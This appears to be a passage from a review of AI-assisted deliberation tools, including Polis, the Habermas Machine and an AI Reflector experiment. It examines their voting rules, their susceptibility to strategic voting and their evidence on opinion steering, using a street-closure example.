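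A side-by-side comparison lists each camp's main statements in its own column. Polis chooses these partly by *representativeness*, the probability that someone in a group agrees with a statement divided by the same probability for everyone else. In the residents' example, full closure scores (8/9)/(1/6) = 5.3 for the supporters, and weekend closure scores 1. A comparison built this way would feature full closure and omit weekend closure, while a list of common ground would feature weekend closure and omit full closure. Residents who saw only the columns would think the group was more divided than residents who saw only the list, even though both displays come from the same votes.

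Other platforms set the categories in advance. On Decidim Barcelona, the city council's participation website, comments are labelled as for, against or neutral towards a proposal. Aragón, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberative Platform Design*, found that negative comments were more likely to start discussions. They conclude that the interface helped people deliberate, though longer threads may just be longer quarrels. Under these labels, the wheelchair point would probably count as "against", although its author might accept a closure that let her neighbour's taxi through.

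*Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) proposes selecting whole points of view instead of single comments. Its method records which arguments conflict, finds which sets of arguments can be accepted together, and applies justified representation to those sets. Readers would then see an objection along with the arguments that support it. But someone has to decide which arguments conflict. If "close the street" and "let taxis in" are recorded as contradictory, closing the street to everything except taxis can't appear as a single position.

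Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no study had examined how showing participants the map affects their behaviour. Some organisers turn it off because they fear it could bias participants.

### Insincere votes, duplicates and early arrivals

Participants who understand a rule can vote to exploit it. Suppose the three opponents who would accept weekend closure vote against it, hoping to block any closure. The proposal's Polis score then falls from 0.44 to 0.11. Giving each group equal weight protects a small group, but it also gives that group something close to a veto.

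Justified representation is open to the opposite trick. If the opponents withhold their approval from the statement about keeping residents informed, they approve nothing on the list and can claim a place on it for a statement about deliveries. *Bridging Systems* also predicts that people will use fake or manipulated accounts against bridging algorithms, as they already do against other rankings.

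People can also submit the same point many times. When statements are ranked by total support, three versions of a popular one can fill all three places. Duplicates may also distort a map, because each one adds a column to the table and pulls the axes towards its subject. In Syed and colleagues' simulations, a coalition that flooded the discussion with similar submissions cut the share of available reasons that voters saw from 0.81 to 0.34. When the ranking was adjusted for the number of authors, the share fell only to 0.44. Real campaigners may be less predictable than these simulated agents.

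People often submit duplicate comments without intending to manipulate the result. Small and colleagues note that duplicates become more likely as a conversation grows. In the Uber consultation, moderators removed about half of the nearly 200 comments before the software analysed anything, because they were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Moderators making such selections can easily mistake an unfamiliar point for an irrelevant one.

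Timing favours some statements even when nobody cheats. Statements submitted early collect more votes, and early participants never see later statements unless they return. Ranking statements by their rate of agreement instead of their number of votes helps, but it can overrate statements with very few votes. Polis adjusts the rate to reduce this problem, but 3 agreements out of 3 still scores 0.80 and 80 out of 100 scores 0.79, so a statement that only three people have voted on ranks slightly ahead.

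Polis also shows new statements more often. It chooses what to show next partly at random, with a weight of

[*P*(agree) × (1 − *P*(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

where *N* is the number of votes so far and *E* measures how well the statement separates people on the map. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and approaches 1 as votes arrive. After squaring, that gives a new statement an advantage of about eighty to one over a statement with a great many votes. Against a statement with 20 votes, whose last factor is still 1.5, the advantage is only 36 to one. Polis also assumes until people vote that half of them will pass on a new statement, which lowers its weight further. *It Takes Three to Converse* puts the resulting advantage over an evenly divided statement with 20 votes at about ten to one. Small and colleagues say that conversations remain sensitive to timing despite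 this boost.

### Whether the order changes minds

A search found no experiments that varied the order of contributions within a deliberating group. The nearest evidence comes from simulations in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018). Group members who waited longer before first speaking gained more influence over the others in the long run, because they could listen and then offer a more accurate estimate. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that the first speaker has the most effect on a discussion's outcome. It argues that both can be true, since early speakers may shape the current discussion while late speakers earn lasting trust.

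*Beyond Polarization* (2026) used a language model to score the support expressed in 6,232 statements from 460 real group discussions of agenda items. Each extra point of average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a 1.6-point shift towards the proposal on an 11-point opinion scale. The association was weaker among people who hadn't spoken, but still present. This is consistent with people's opinions being affected by what they hear, so the choice of which comments to show them could also affect their opinions. But people in groups that were already moving towards a proposal may have voiced more support for it, and the analysis doesn't address the order of comments.

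An organiser with enough groups could test whether order affects votes by giving each group the same three statements in its own random order and comparing the results. The evidence from search pages, where position affected some attitudes but not others, is a weak guide here because people in a group discussion can return to the third statement whenever someone brings it up.

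## Drafting a group statement and revising it after criticism

A summary can report that seven residents want the street closed and four don't. A group statement is harder to write because everyone in the group should be able to endorse it, and the wording that wins their endorsement may also settle the question they are debating.

The best-known system for writing group statements is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced and tested it on British adults in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works like a *caucus mediator*, who hears each party in private and then proposes a text, and the members of the group never talk to one another.

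### From private opinions to a revised text

In the experiments, groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question. With the twelve residents, the procedure would run as follows:

1. *Private opinions.* Each resident has five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words. The twelfth writes about her neighbour's taxi.
2. *Candidate drafts.* A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
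3. *Predicted endorsement.* A smaller model, the reward model, reads one resident's opinion and one draft, and scores how much that resident would agree with it. The scores give a predicted ranking of the 16 drafts for each resident.
4. *A simulated election.* A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and keeps only the winner.
5. *A real election.* The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The residents rate and rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
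6. *Criticism.* Each resident privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
7. *Revision.* The model writes new drafts from the opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms, and both elections take place again. Finally, the residents choose between the first statement and the revised one.

Accounts differ on the number of drafts per statement. The original paper gives 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later assessment co-written by most of the original team's leaders, mentions 32, but only as an example. Members saw four statements in each round, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). At 16 drafts per statement, that makes 64 drafts, 60 of which members never see. Members make the final choice, but only among statements selected using predictions about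 them.

The reward model learned from people who had ranked statements in earlier rounds. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(*i*, *s*) is the score for person *i* and statement *s*, then

*P*(*i* prefers *s* to *t*) = e^*r*(*i*, *s*) / (e^*r*(*i*, *s*) + e^*r*(*i*, *t*))

If an opponent's scores are 2 for a draft about safety and 1 for a draft about closure, the model predicts a 73% chance that she prefers the safety draft. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

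### Three drafts and twelve ballots

Suppose the residents have three drafts to rank: A (close the street), B (make the street safer) and C (keep it open and add crossings).

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | C | A |

If we count only first choices, A wins with five votes, against four for C and three for B. If we eliminate B, which has the fewest first choices, and transfer its votes, A beats C by 7 to 5. The Schulze method instead compares the drafts in pairs, and B wins because it beats A by 7 to 5 and C by 8 to 4.

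The Schulze method always chooses a draft that beats each of the others, but sometimes no draft does. Suppose five residents rank three drafts A>B>C, four rank them B>C>A and three rank them C>A>B. Then A beats B by 8 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 5, so the wins form a circle. The method resolves this by comparing chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its weakest win. The chain from A through B to C has strength 8, while C's direct win over A has strength 7, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win over B has strength 8 and the chain from B through C to A has strength 7. A therefore wins.

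Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, which copes with *clones*, drafts that every member ranks next to each other. A language model that writes 16 drafts will often produce near-copies. If it added "shut the street to cars" to the first election, the five residents who put closure first might split three to two between the versions, and C would then have the most first choices. B would still win under the Schulze method because it beats both closure versions by 7 to 5.

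### Agreement on the words or on the street

Every resident ranks B first or second, but they may still disagree about what should happen to the street, because "make the street safer" doesn't say how. A supporter may read it as a first step towards closure, and an opponent may read it as a promise of crossings.

An organiser can check whether B is a real compromise by making the statement specific. Suppose B would in practice mean a 20 mph limit and wider pavements. If the rankings stay the same once residents know this, B is a real compromise. But if the two residents who rank B>A>C find a speed limit too weak and move closure (A) to first place, A beats B by 7 to 5. A quicker check is to ask each resident what the statement rules out. If some say closure and others say keeping the street open to cars, they have not agreed on much.

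A vague statement can still be useful when a group wants to record a shared aim before arguing about how to achieve it. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse it because it records a disagreement fairly. For example, a statement could say that everyone wants fewer accidents, that seven residents favor closing the street and four oppose it because of deliveries and traffic, and that a taxi must be able to reach disabled residents' doors. Most of the twelve could accept that as accurate without agreeing on whether to close the street.

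However, supporting a plan is different from agreeing that a statement describes the group fairly. The experiments asked members how strongly they agreed with a statement and how good its argument was. Neither rating shows whether the statement reported a member's own opinion correctly.

Criticism can make a vague draft more precise. The twelfth resident might ask, "Safer for whom?" A revised B could then promise door-to-door access for disabled residents, which few of the others would oppose. Criticism can also make a draft vaguer, if each critic objects to a different detail and the revision drops every disputed detail.

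### What the 2024 experiments found

The study's total of 5,734 participants covers several experiments, so it isn't the sample size for any single result. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups. In each group of six, the researchers picked one person at random to write a statement for the other five. The mediators were nonprofessionals trained to write an effective statement, and they could earn a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs.

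Members preferred the AI's statement to the human one 56% of the time, a clear but modest lead over coached amateurs. This comparison covers only first drafts, because there was no criticism round. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, and length affected members' rankings and ratings. Members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

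A set of 155 people who hadn't been in the groups found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. According to the paper's abstract, they also found them fairer. In the detailed results, they thought the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

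#### Whether criticism improved the statements

Members chose the revised statement over the first one in 64 to 68% of cases. People may like a text more because they have just worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment, with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that was not given them. Members gave higher ranks to the statements that used the criticisms, which suggests that the content of the criticisms made a difference.

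#### Convergence

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. Since one person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, this rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

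Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Exposure to other people's views therefore can't explain the whole effect. The statements may have organised the reasons better, persuaded people, or made them feel they should side with a text written for the group. Views also converged somewhat in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. This exploratory finding suggests that mediation itself, more than anything special about the AI, brings people together.

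#### The weight of the minority

The researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers with a language model and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how far each group statement lay towards the minority's end. In simplified form,

position of statement = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

The minority made up 29% of members on average, and its weight *w* in the first statements was also 0.29. In the statements revised after criticism, *w* rose to 0.36. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

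Tessler and colleagues conclude that the system avoids a tyranny of the majority. The measure supports a narrower claim, because it records which side a statement leans towards but not the reasons it gives. A statement could move towards the opponents of closure without mentioning deliveries, let alone wheelchair access. Positions on the line also accounted for only 41% of the variation in people's stated opinions. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

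#### A virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, a sample of 200 people that resembled the British population met online for three one-hour sessions, without hearing from experts. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
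| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Separate groups may move the same way because they found the same good reasons or because the same AI influenced them all. The researchers checked whether groups moved more when the AI's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the members' opinions did, and found no clear relationship. They infer that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts.

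The check cannot establish that. It could miss a weak relationship, and a statement can persuade people without leaning further than the group's middle opinion. There was also no comparison assembly without AI. Still, a simple partisan bias would not easily explain why support rose for both easier asylum and national pride.

### What a reward for endorsement rewards

Michael Henry Tessler told the press that DeepMind trained the model to find overlap between people's ideas and not to persuade (reproduced in the blog Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”*, 2024). That describes the aim, but the training signal was people's rankings and ratings, which reward anything that makes people rank a statement highly.

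A statement can earn a high rank because it captures what members think, because it says too little for anyone to reject, or because it changes their minds as they read. People ranked the training statements after reading them, so an opponent of some policy would rank a statement highly if it won her over. The reward model would then learn that people with opinions like hers endorse such statements, because her ranking doesn't show whether the text matched her view or changed it.

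Choosing the draft with the highest predicted endorsement can increase accuracy, vagueness and persuasiveness together. Suppose, for simplicity, that the group votes as one person and that predicted endorsement is the sum of these three qualities, which vary independently and equally. The best of 16 drafts will have a total about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, on average. It will therefore be about 1.77/√3, or one standard deviation, more accurate than a typical draft, and also vaguer and more persuasive by the same amount. Real drafts won't divide so neatly, but selection by endorsement alone can't favour accuracy over the other two qualities.

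In the 2024 results, the minority's weight in the statements is some evidence of accuracy. Outside raters also found the statements informative, which counts against blandness, at least in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues concede in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in larger groups might lead to short, bland statements. If each specific promise is acceptable to 90% of people, independently of one another, all five members of a small group will accept it 59% of the time, but all twelve residents will accept it only 28% of the time. The Schulze method doesn't require unanimity, so these figures overstate the pressure towards blandness.

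Group members who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the others' initial views. Tessler and colleagues think a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift, but a persuasive statement would produce the same pattern.

### Protecting groups that a majority can outvote

Chooi and colleagues object to the voting rule, the Schulze method, because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Minorities in the 2024 study received extra weight only on average, so no particular group was guaranteed it.

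The street election shows that a draft can win by a narrow margin. If the two residents who ranked B>A>C switch to A>B>C, closure beats both other drafts by 7 to 5. The Schulze method then chooses it, although five residents still rank it last.

The alternative that Chooi and colleagues propose is the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. It gives every group the power to block the drafts it likes least, in proportion to the group's size. In a room of *n* people, a group *T* blocks a draft if all its members prefer every draft in some set *S* to it, and

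share of all drafts in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n*

The core consists of the drafts that no group can block. After the switch, the five residents who rank closure last prefer both other drafts. That is 2/3 of the drafts, which is greater than 1 − 5/12, so they block closure. The seven who rank C last block C, leaving only B. B is also the only draft in the core on the original ballots, so the two approaches agree on those ballots.

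With 16 drafts, one of twelve residents can block the draft she likes least, because the other 15 drafts are a larger share of the drafts (15/16) than the other 11 residents are of the group (11/12). Majority voting never gives her this power. But blocking a draft won't help her if she wants the statement to cover wheelchair access and all 16 drafts leave it out.

#### How many drafts are enough

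A language model could write any number of statements, so a guarantee that covers only 16 of them is weak if a seventeenth would have been better for everyone. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure *S* by how often the model would write such statements, and they add a small allowance ε to the right-hand side of the condition. The smaller the ε at which nobody can block a statement, the better that statement represents common ground.

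They prove that, for any ε above zero, at least a fraction ε of what the model writes meets the standard. With ε = 0.1, the probability that a batch of 16 drafts contains a suitable one is therefore at least 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. With 30 drafts, it is over 95%.

Finding that draft takes far more work. Chooi and colleagues' procedure collects many drafts, then picks members at random, one at a time, to delete the draft they like least among those left. The last remaining draft wins. The number of drafts required grows with 1/ε² (apart from a slowly growing factor), and they prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts, whether the group has twelve members or a million. No resident would read that many, so in practice the procedure would have to use predicted preferences instead of real ones.

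Far fewer drafts were enough in their experiments, which used GPT-5 mini to simulate 100 voters and write 100 statements on each topic. Each voting rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The table gives the average ε for two of the six topics.

| Way of choosing | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
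| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Elimination and transfer | 0.0203 | 0.0050 |
| First choices only | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

Counting only first choices did worse than picking a statement at random. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, did much worse than the veto procedure in relative terms, but its score of 0.0108 means ignoring only about one voter in a hundred. On these data, it usually picked a statement close to common ground. The reason to replace it is that it would not do so in some unusual groups, and we can't tell from simulated voters how common those groups are.

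The researchers also asked the language model to write a common-ground statement directly. This worked fairly well for a mixed population. When all the simulated voters were conservative, the results were much worse, sometimes worse than a random statement, while the veto procedure still scored close to zero. A model's general estimate of what people can agree on may not fit a particular group, especially one as specific as the residents of one street.

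#### Who writes the menu

Each group's power to veto a statement depends on the mix of drafts, which can work for or against the group. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, a rule that ignores clones chooses the insult. Under the veto core, a minority of just over 1% can block it.

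But suppose the model writes 15 drafts in favour of closing the street and one against. The seven supporters can block the only opposing draft, while the four opponents can only strike out the versions of closure they like least. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. Even under a fair voting rule, whoever sets up the drafting model may be able to steer the group by skewing that mix.

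### Objections and the designers' replies

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. He also notes that a language model wrote the candidate questions, so an AI system helped set the agenda. The researchers supplied 175 examples and vetted the results, removing questions that might provoke offensive comments.

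In reply to the first point, Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can express a range of opinions and that disagreement may persist. The example about the taxi and the crossings would fit that description, but picking statements by predicted agreement doesn't particularly favor statements like it. The agenda is easier to fix, since a council can write its own question.

The second point is harder to answer. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The residents will still live beside each other after the vote. Someone who has heard the twelfth resident describe her neighbour's difficulties may treat the matter differently from someone who has read a clause about access.

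Tessler and colleagues largely grant this in their 2026 assessment. Giving opinions privately protects people from pressure to say what others want to hear, but the method does little to build trust or empathy, and nobody yet knows whether a policy lasts without them. The researchers suggest that a human facilitator could edit the system's first drafts before the group sees them. This restores the discussion but also introduces the facilitator's biases.

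#### Errors in the predicted votes

The simulated election is fair only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences about equally well. Tessler and colleagues cite the philosophers Lazar and Manuali on this point. The model's predictions may be wrong for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If they are wrong for the twelfth resident, the draft she would have ranked first may be among the 60 that nobody sees.

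Tessler and colleagues admit that no model will predict preferences perfectly. They suggest exploring two remedies: letting members see and correct the predictions, and asking members to clarify when a prediction is uncertain. But correcting a prediction takes effort, and people whose preferences are predicted wrongly because they find writing difficult may be the least able to explain the mistake in writing.

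#### Larger groups

The experiments used groups of about five people. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would produce a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could inspect the text at each level.

This is easier to check than one statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, but it could leave out the views of scattered minorities. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 people share the concern about wheelchair access, and each sits at a different table. If the table statements drop points that only one person made, the concern disappears at the first level. Seating some of the 80 together would help, but organisers would have to know about the concern before the discussion began.

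#### Advice or decision

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, see value in such systems but argue that their outputs should never bind anyone. They regard the will of a group as indeterminate, partly because reasonable voting rules give different answers. With the residents' twelve ballots, for example, closure wins if we count first choices, but a safer street wins if we compare pairs. On this view, an AI statement is one reasonable picture of the group. It can show people common ground they hadn't noticed and help them rethink their own views.

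They give three reasons against going further. People can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand, and few will understand how a reward model scored them. A language model can't be held accountable for a decision, since it will produce a plausible justification for almost anything. And if people come to believe that a machine knows what they want better than they do, they may stop contesting it.

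Ordinary voting also depends on an arbitrary choice of rule. Revel and Pénigaud reply that voters state their own preferences, and anyone can see that each vote counts once. The Habermas Machine partly meets this standard because members vote in the last step, but the earlier selection of drafts does not meet it.

They also doubt that the system can scale, because they say it needs a separate reward model for each participant. This seems to be a misreading, since the original paper describes a single model that takes each person's opinion as input. They also question whether such a complex system is necessary. In another study they discuss, participants liked statements that a language model wrote directly about as much as those from a more elaborate procedure. By contrast, when the Habermas Machine's designers removed parts of their system in turn, they found that the simulated election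 contributed most to endorsement.

If the council treats the statement as advice, the residents can still say that it misrepresents them. That is harder once the council has published it as the view of the whole street, because a resident who objects then appears to disagree with her neighbours, even though she may disagree only with the draft.

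## AI that questions and criticises participants' reasoning

Residents who criticise a draft statement are checking the AI's work. Organisers can also reverse the roles and have an AI test the residents' reasoning, often in a private chat before the group meets. Suppose a supporter of the closure writes, "It will make the street safer for children." The AI could do one of three things:

- *Supply an argument:* "Closing the street would send lorries past the school on the next road."
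- *Criticise her argument:* "You haven't shown that through traffic causes the accidents."
- *Ask a question:* "How would closing the street make children safer?"

If the AI supplies an argument, she only has to judge it, and she may not know whether lorries would use that road. If it criticises her argument, she is at least defending her own idea, but the AI has already decided where the idea is weak. If it asks her a question, she has to develop the argument and find its weaknesses herself. She may realise she has no idea how the accidents happened, or she may remember two that involved drivers taking a short cut. Either way, she can explain her view at the meeting because she worked it out on her own.

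Some questions prompt more thought than others. A resident who is asked "Why do you support closure?" can list reasons for what she already believes, which people tend to do anyway when they think alone. "How would closure work, step by step?" is harder to answer. In a 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues, people who had to explain how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and less extreme in their views.

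Ordinary chatbots don't work this way unless someone sets them up to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that logical arguments were the models' main persuasive technique whether users asked open questions, expressed emotions, corrected the model or told anecdotes. But constant questioning doesn't help a resident who just wants to know how many cars use the street. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a paper on urban planning, notes that some citizens mainly want facts while others want to reflect, and it proposes testing different versions of an AI with people before using one in a real consultation.

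### How questions can lead

A question can contain an argument. Asking "How should the council handle the extra traffic next door?" assumes there will be extra traffic, and asking a resident "Have you thought about wheelchair users?" implies that she should have.

Open questions can also steer people toward one side. Suppose the AI asks every supporter, "What could go wrong?" and every opponent, "What worries you most?" Both questions are reasonable and neither contains an opinion, but every answer is a reason against closure. The residents would arrive at the meeting having rehearsed the case against closure, and each would rightly say that the reasons were their own.

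OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists one-sided coverage as a form of bias in a chatbot's answers. A chatbot's questions can also be one-sided, and this is harder to notice because each resident sees only her own chat. An organiser could check for it with the symmetry test, by comparing the questions that supporters and opponents received.

### The AI Reflector experiment

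*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, reports the largest test of an AI that questions people before group discussion. The 1,173 American participants formed 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some recipients of Medicaid (public health insurance) to work, study or volunteer, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

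Participants read a short, neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, which the researchers assigned at random:

- *AI reflection* (128 groups) was a chat with the AI Reflector, a version of Google's Gemma 4 model with special instructions.
- *Written reflection* (132 groups) meant writing answers to questions about their own view, what they knew and didn't know, and how an opponent might reason.
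- *No reflection* (131 groups) meant watching an unrelated video.

After rating the policy again, they joined two other people from the same condition for a ten-minute text discussion with no AI present. They then gave a final rating.

The Reflector's instructions were to stay neutral, write only two or three sentences at a time, and not praise or criticise anyone's position. They also discouraged repeated requests for reasons on the same side. However, the Reflector could mention one competing consideration directly, and it spent the last two minutes helping participants sum up their views. The experiment therefore tested questions, occasional arguments and a summary together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

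One published conversation shows how a question can come close to being an argument. A participant opposed facial recognition because it invades privacy. The AI replied that a supporter might see identifying suspects in a crowd as a necessary trade-off for public safety, and asked how such a person would think about privacy. In the discussion, the participant acknowledged that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but still gave the policy the lowest rating.

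In another conversation, a supporter of the Medicaid rule said that people who receive assistance should contribute to society, and later said that health is the source of wealth. The AI asked how the first idea fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy to work. The participant found the logic "somewhat circular" and lowered their rating from 5 to 4 after the discussion. Both ideas were the participant's own, but the AI chose to point out the tension between them. A question about recipients who could easily work might have strengthened the participant's support.

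#### Better discussions

The researchers measured quality with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme that scores contributions for justification, respect and effort to build consensus. They adapted it for online chat, scored every relevant message on seven dimensions and averaged the totals for each group. The table shows the differences in points, followed in brackets by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference divided by the typical spread between groups.

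| Comparison | All groups | Groups that disagreed at the start | Groups on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reflection and no reflection | +0.23 (0.31) | +0.27 (0.38) | +0.03 (0.04) |
| AI reflection and written reflection | +0.19 (0.27) | +0.22 (0.30) | +0.05 (0.07) |
| Written reflection and no reflection | +0.03 (0.05) | +0.05 (0.08) | −0.02 (−0.04) |

A *d* of 0.31 is a fairly small improvement. About 62% of the groups that used the AI scored above the median group in the no-reflection condition, compared with the 50% expected if the AI had no effect. The advantage over no reflection remained in all the researchers' alternative analyses. The advantage over written reflection is less certain, because it could be due to chance when the analysis gives equal weight to each group member instead of each message.

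Li and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. The table fits that conclusion, but only 88 groups were one-sided, and the published margins of error are wide enough that the difference between one-sided and divided groups could be due to chance. The difference is also hard to separate from the subject discussed, because more than half of the groups on public broadcasting were one-sided, compared with about a sixth of those on facial recognition.

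It is even less clear what improved. The AI groups scored higher than the no-reflection groups on justification, respect for counterarguments and consensus-building, but each difference, taken alone, could be due to chance. Their justifications were clearly better only when compared with those of the written-reflection groups. That was one of 21 comparisons, and about one in 20 would show a clear difference by chance alone.

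After reflecting, AI users rated their understanding of the other side's reasons higher than people in the other two conditions did. They also reported more empathy with opponents than people who reflected in writing did, though not clearly more than people who watched the video. These differences were small, and most had faded after the discussion.

The AI was worse than written reflection at getting people to notice gaps in their knowledge. In written reflection, 41.7% of participants admitted a gap, compared with 21.5% in the AI chats, perhaps because the written instructions included a direct question about gaps for everyone and the AI chats did not. Admitting a gap didn't predict a better discussion, but a council might still prefer residents who know they haven't seen the traffic figures to those who argue fluently without them.

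#### One model as coach and judge

Gemma 4, the model that questioned participants, also scored the discussions. It wasn't told which condition each message came from, so that information couldn't bias its scores. The scores might still have favoured the participants it had questioned if the chats had taught them to write in a style it rates highly.

The researchers checked Gemma's scores in three ways. First, Gemma scored every message three times, and the group scores from different runs correlated at about 0.95. Gemma was therefore consistent, though it could still have been biased. Second, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescored all the messages, and its group scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. Third, three people rated each of 108 messages. On the messages that both people and Gemma considered relevant, the human total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70. Agreement was much lower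 on some dimensions, including respect for counterarguments (0.49) and respect for groups (0.05).

These figures make it unlikely that Gemma's scores are arbitrary. They don't show whether it overrated the AI condition in particular, because overall agreement can be high despite a small bias towards a third of the groups, and the effect is itself small. Both models also come from Google. Comparing the conditions using Gemini's scores would be a more direct check, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The written condition gives some reassurance, since participants there considered the same questions and their discussions didn't improve, so prompting people to think about what the index measures was evidently not enough to raise their scores.

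#### Whether the AI steered opinion

The AI changed more opinions than the other activities did before the discussion, but by the end the totals were similar.

| | AI reflection | Written reflection | No reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
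| Average size of change by the end | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The last column is a baseline. More than one person in six changed their rating after watching an unrelated video, so much of the change in the other columns is probably just people answering the same question slightly differently.

The paper's effect sizes for the third row, *d* = 0.25 compared with written reflection and 0.18 compared with no reflection, look swapped. The difference from no reflection is larger (0.18 points, compared with 0.12 for written reflection) and the statistical evidence for it is stronger, so its *d* should be larger too. The printed values imply that opinion changes had a spread of 0.48 points in the first comparison and 1.0 in the second. Swapping them gives spreads of 0.67 and 0.72, which is much more plausible. The paper's tables don't include these effect sizes, so they can't be used to check this.

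From the similar totals, Li and colleagues infer that the AI "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants". This goes further than the evidence.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the totals are equal. To show that, the researchers would have to set the largest difference they consider harmless and rule out anything larger. The published figures allow a rough attempt. If the smallest p-value (*p* = 0.43) belongs to the largest gap, the 0.06 points between AI and no reflection, the true effect of the AI probably lies between 0.21 points less change and 0.09 points more. So the AI probably didn't add much to the total amount of change.

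The average size of change doesn't show which way people moved. If six residents move one point towards closure and six move one point away, the average size of change is one point and the group's overall position stays the same. If all twelve move one point towards closure, the average is still one point, but the result of the vote could change.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they report the direction of opinion change separately. On average, participants moved against facial recognition by 0.34 points and against the Medicaid rule by 0.33, and barely moved on broadcasting. The direction didn't differ between conditions. However, each policy had only about 130 people per condition. An AI effect of 0.3 points on one policy would be nearly as large as the average shift on facial recognition, yet the comparison would miss it about half the time if individual changes had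 a spread of about 1.2 points, which is a guess.

By the end, participants' views were about equally extreme in all three conditions. This is evidence against the AI having moved both supporters and opponents towards the middle, which it could have done because it knew each participant's starting rating. The average change in views could miss such an effect, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

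The totals are similar partly because people who had watched the video changed their ratings more during the discussion than AI users did (0.70 points against 0.55). If residents voted straight after their chats, without a discussion first, the earlier figures would matter more. The experiment gives no sign that the AI steered people, but it could have missed a moderate effect on any one policy. The paper's ethics statement is more cautious than its results section and accepts that even a carefully designed neutral AI could steer opinion unintentionally.

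Participants mostly rated the AI as neutral, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Some of the influence may also have come from outside the chat, because the AI could lead participants by suggesting what to search for when they asked for facts. It suggested searches to 53 people, of whom 22 reported searching. Those who searched changed their ratings by 0.76 points before the discussion, more than the discussion itself changed ratings on average. The figure proves little, because the group was tiny and its members chose to search.

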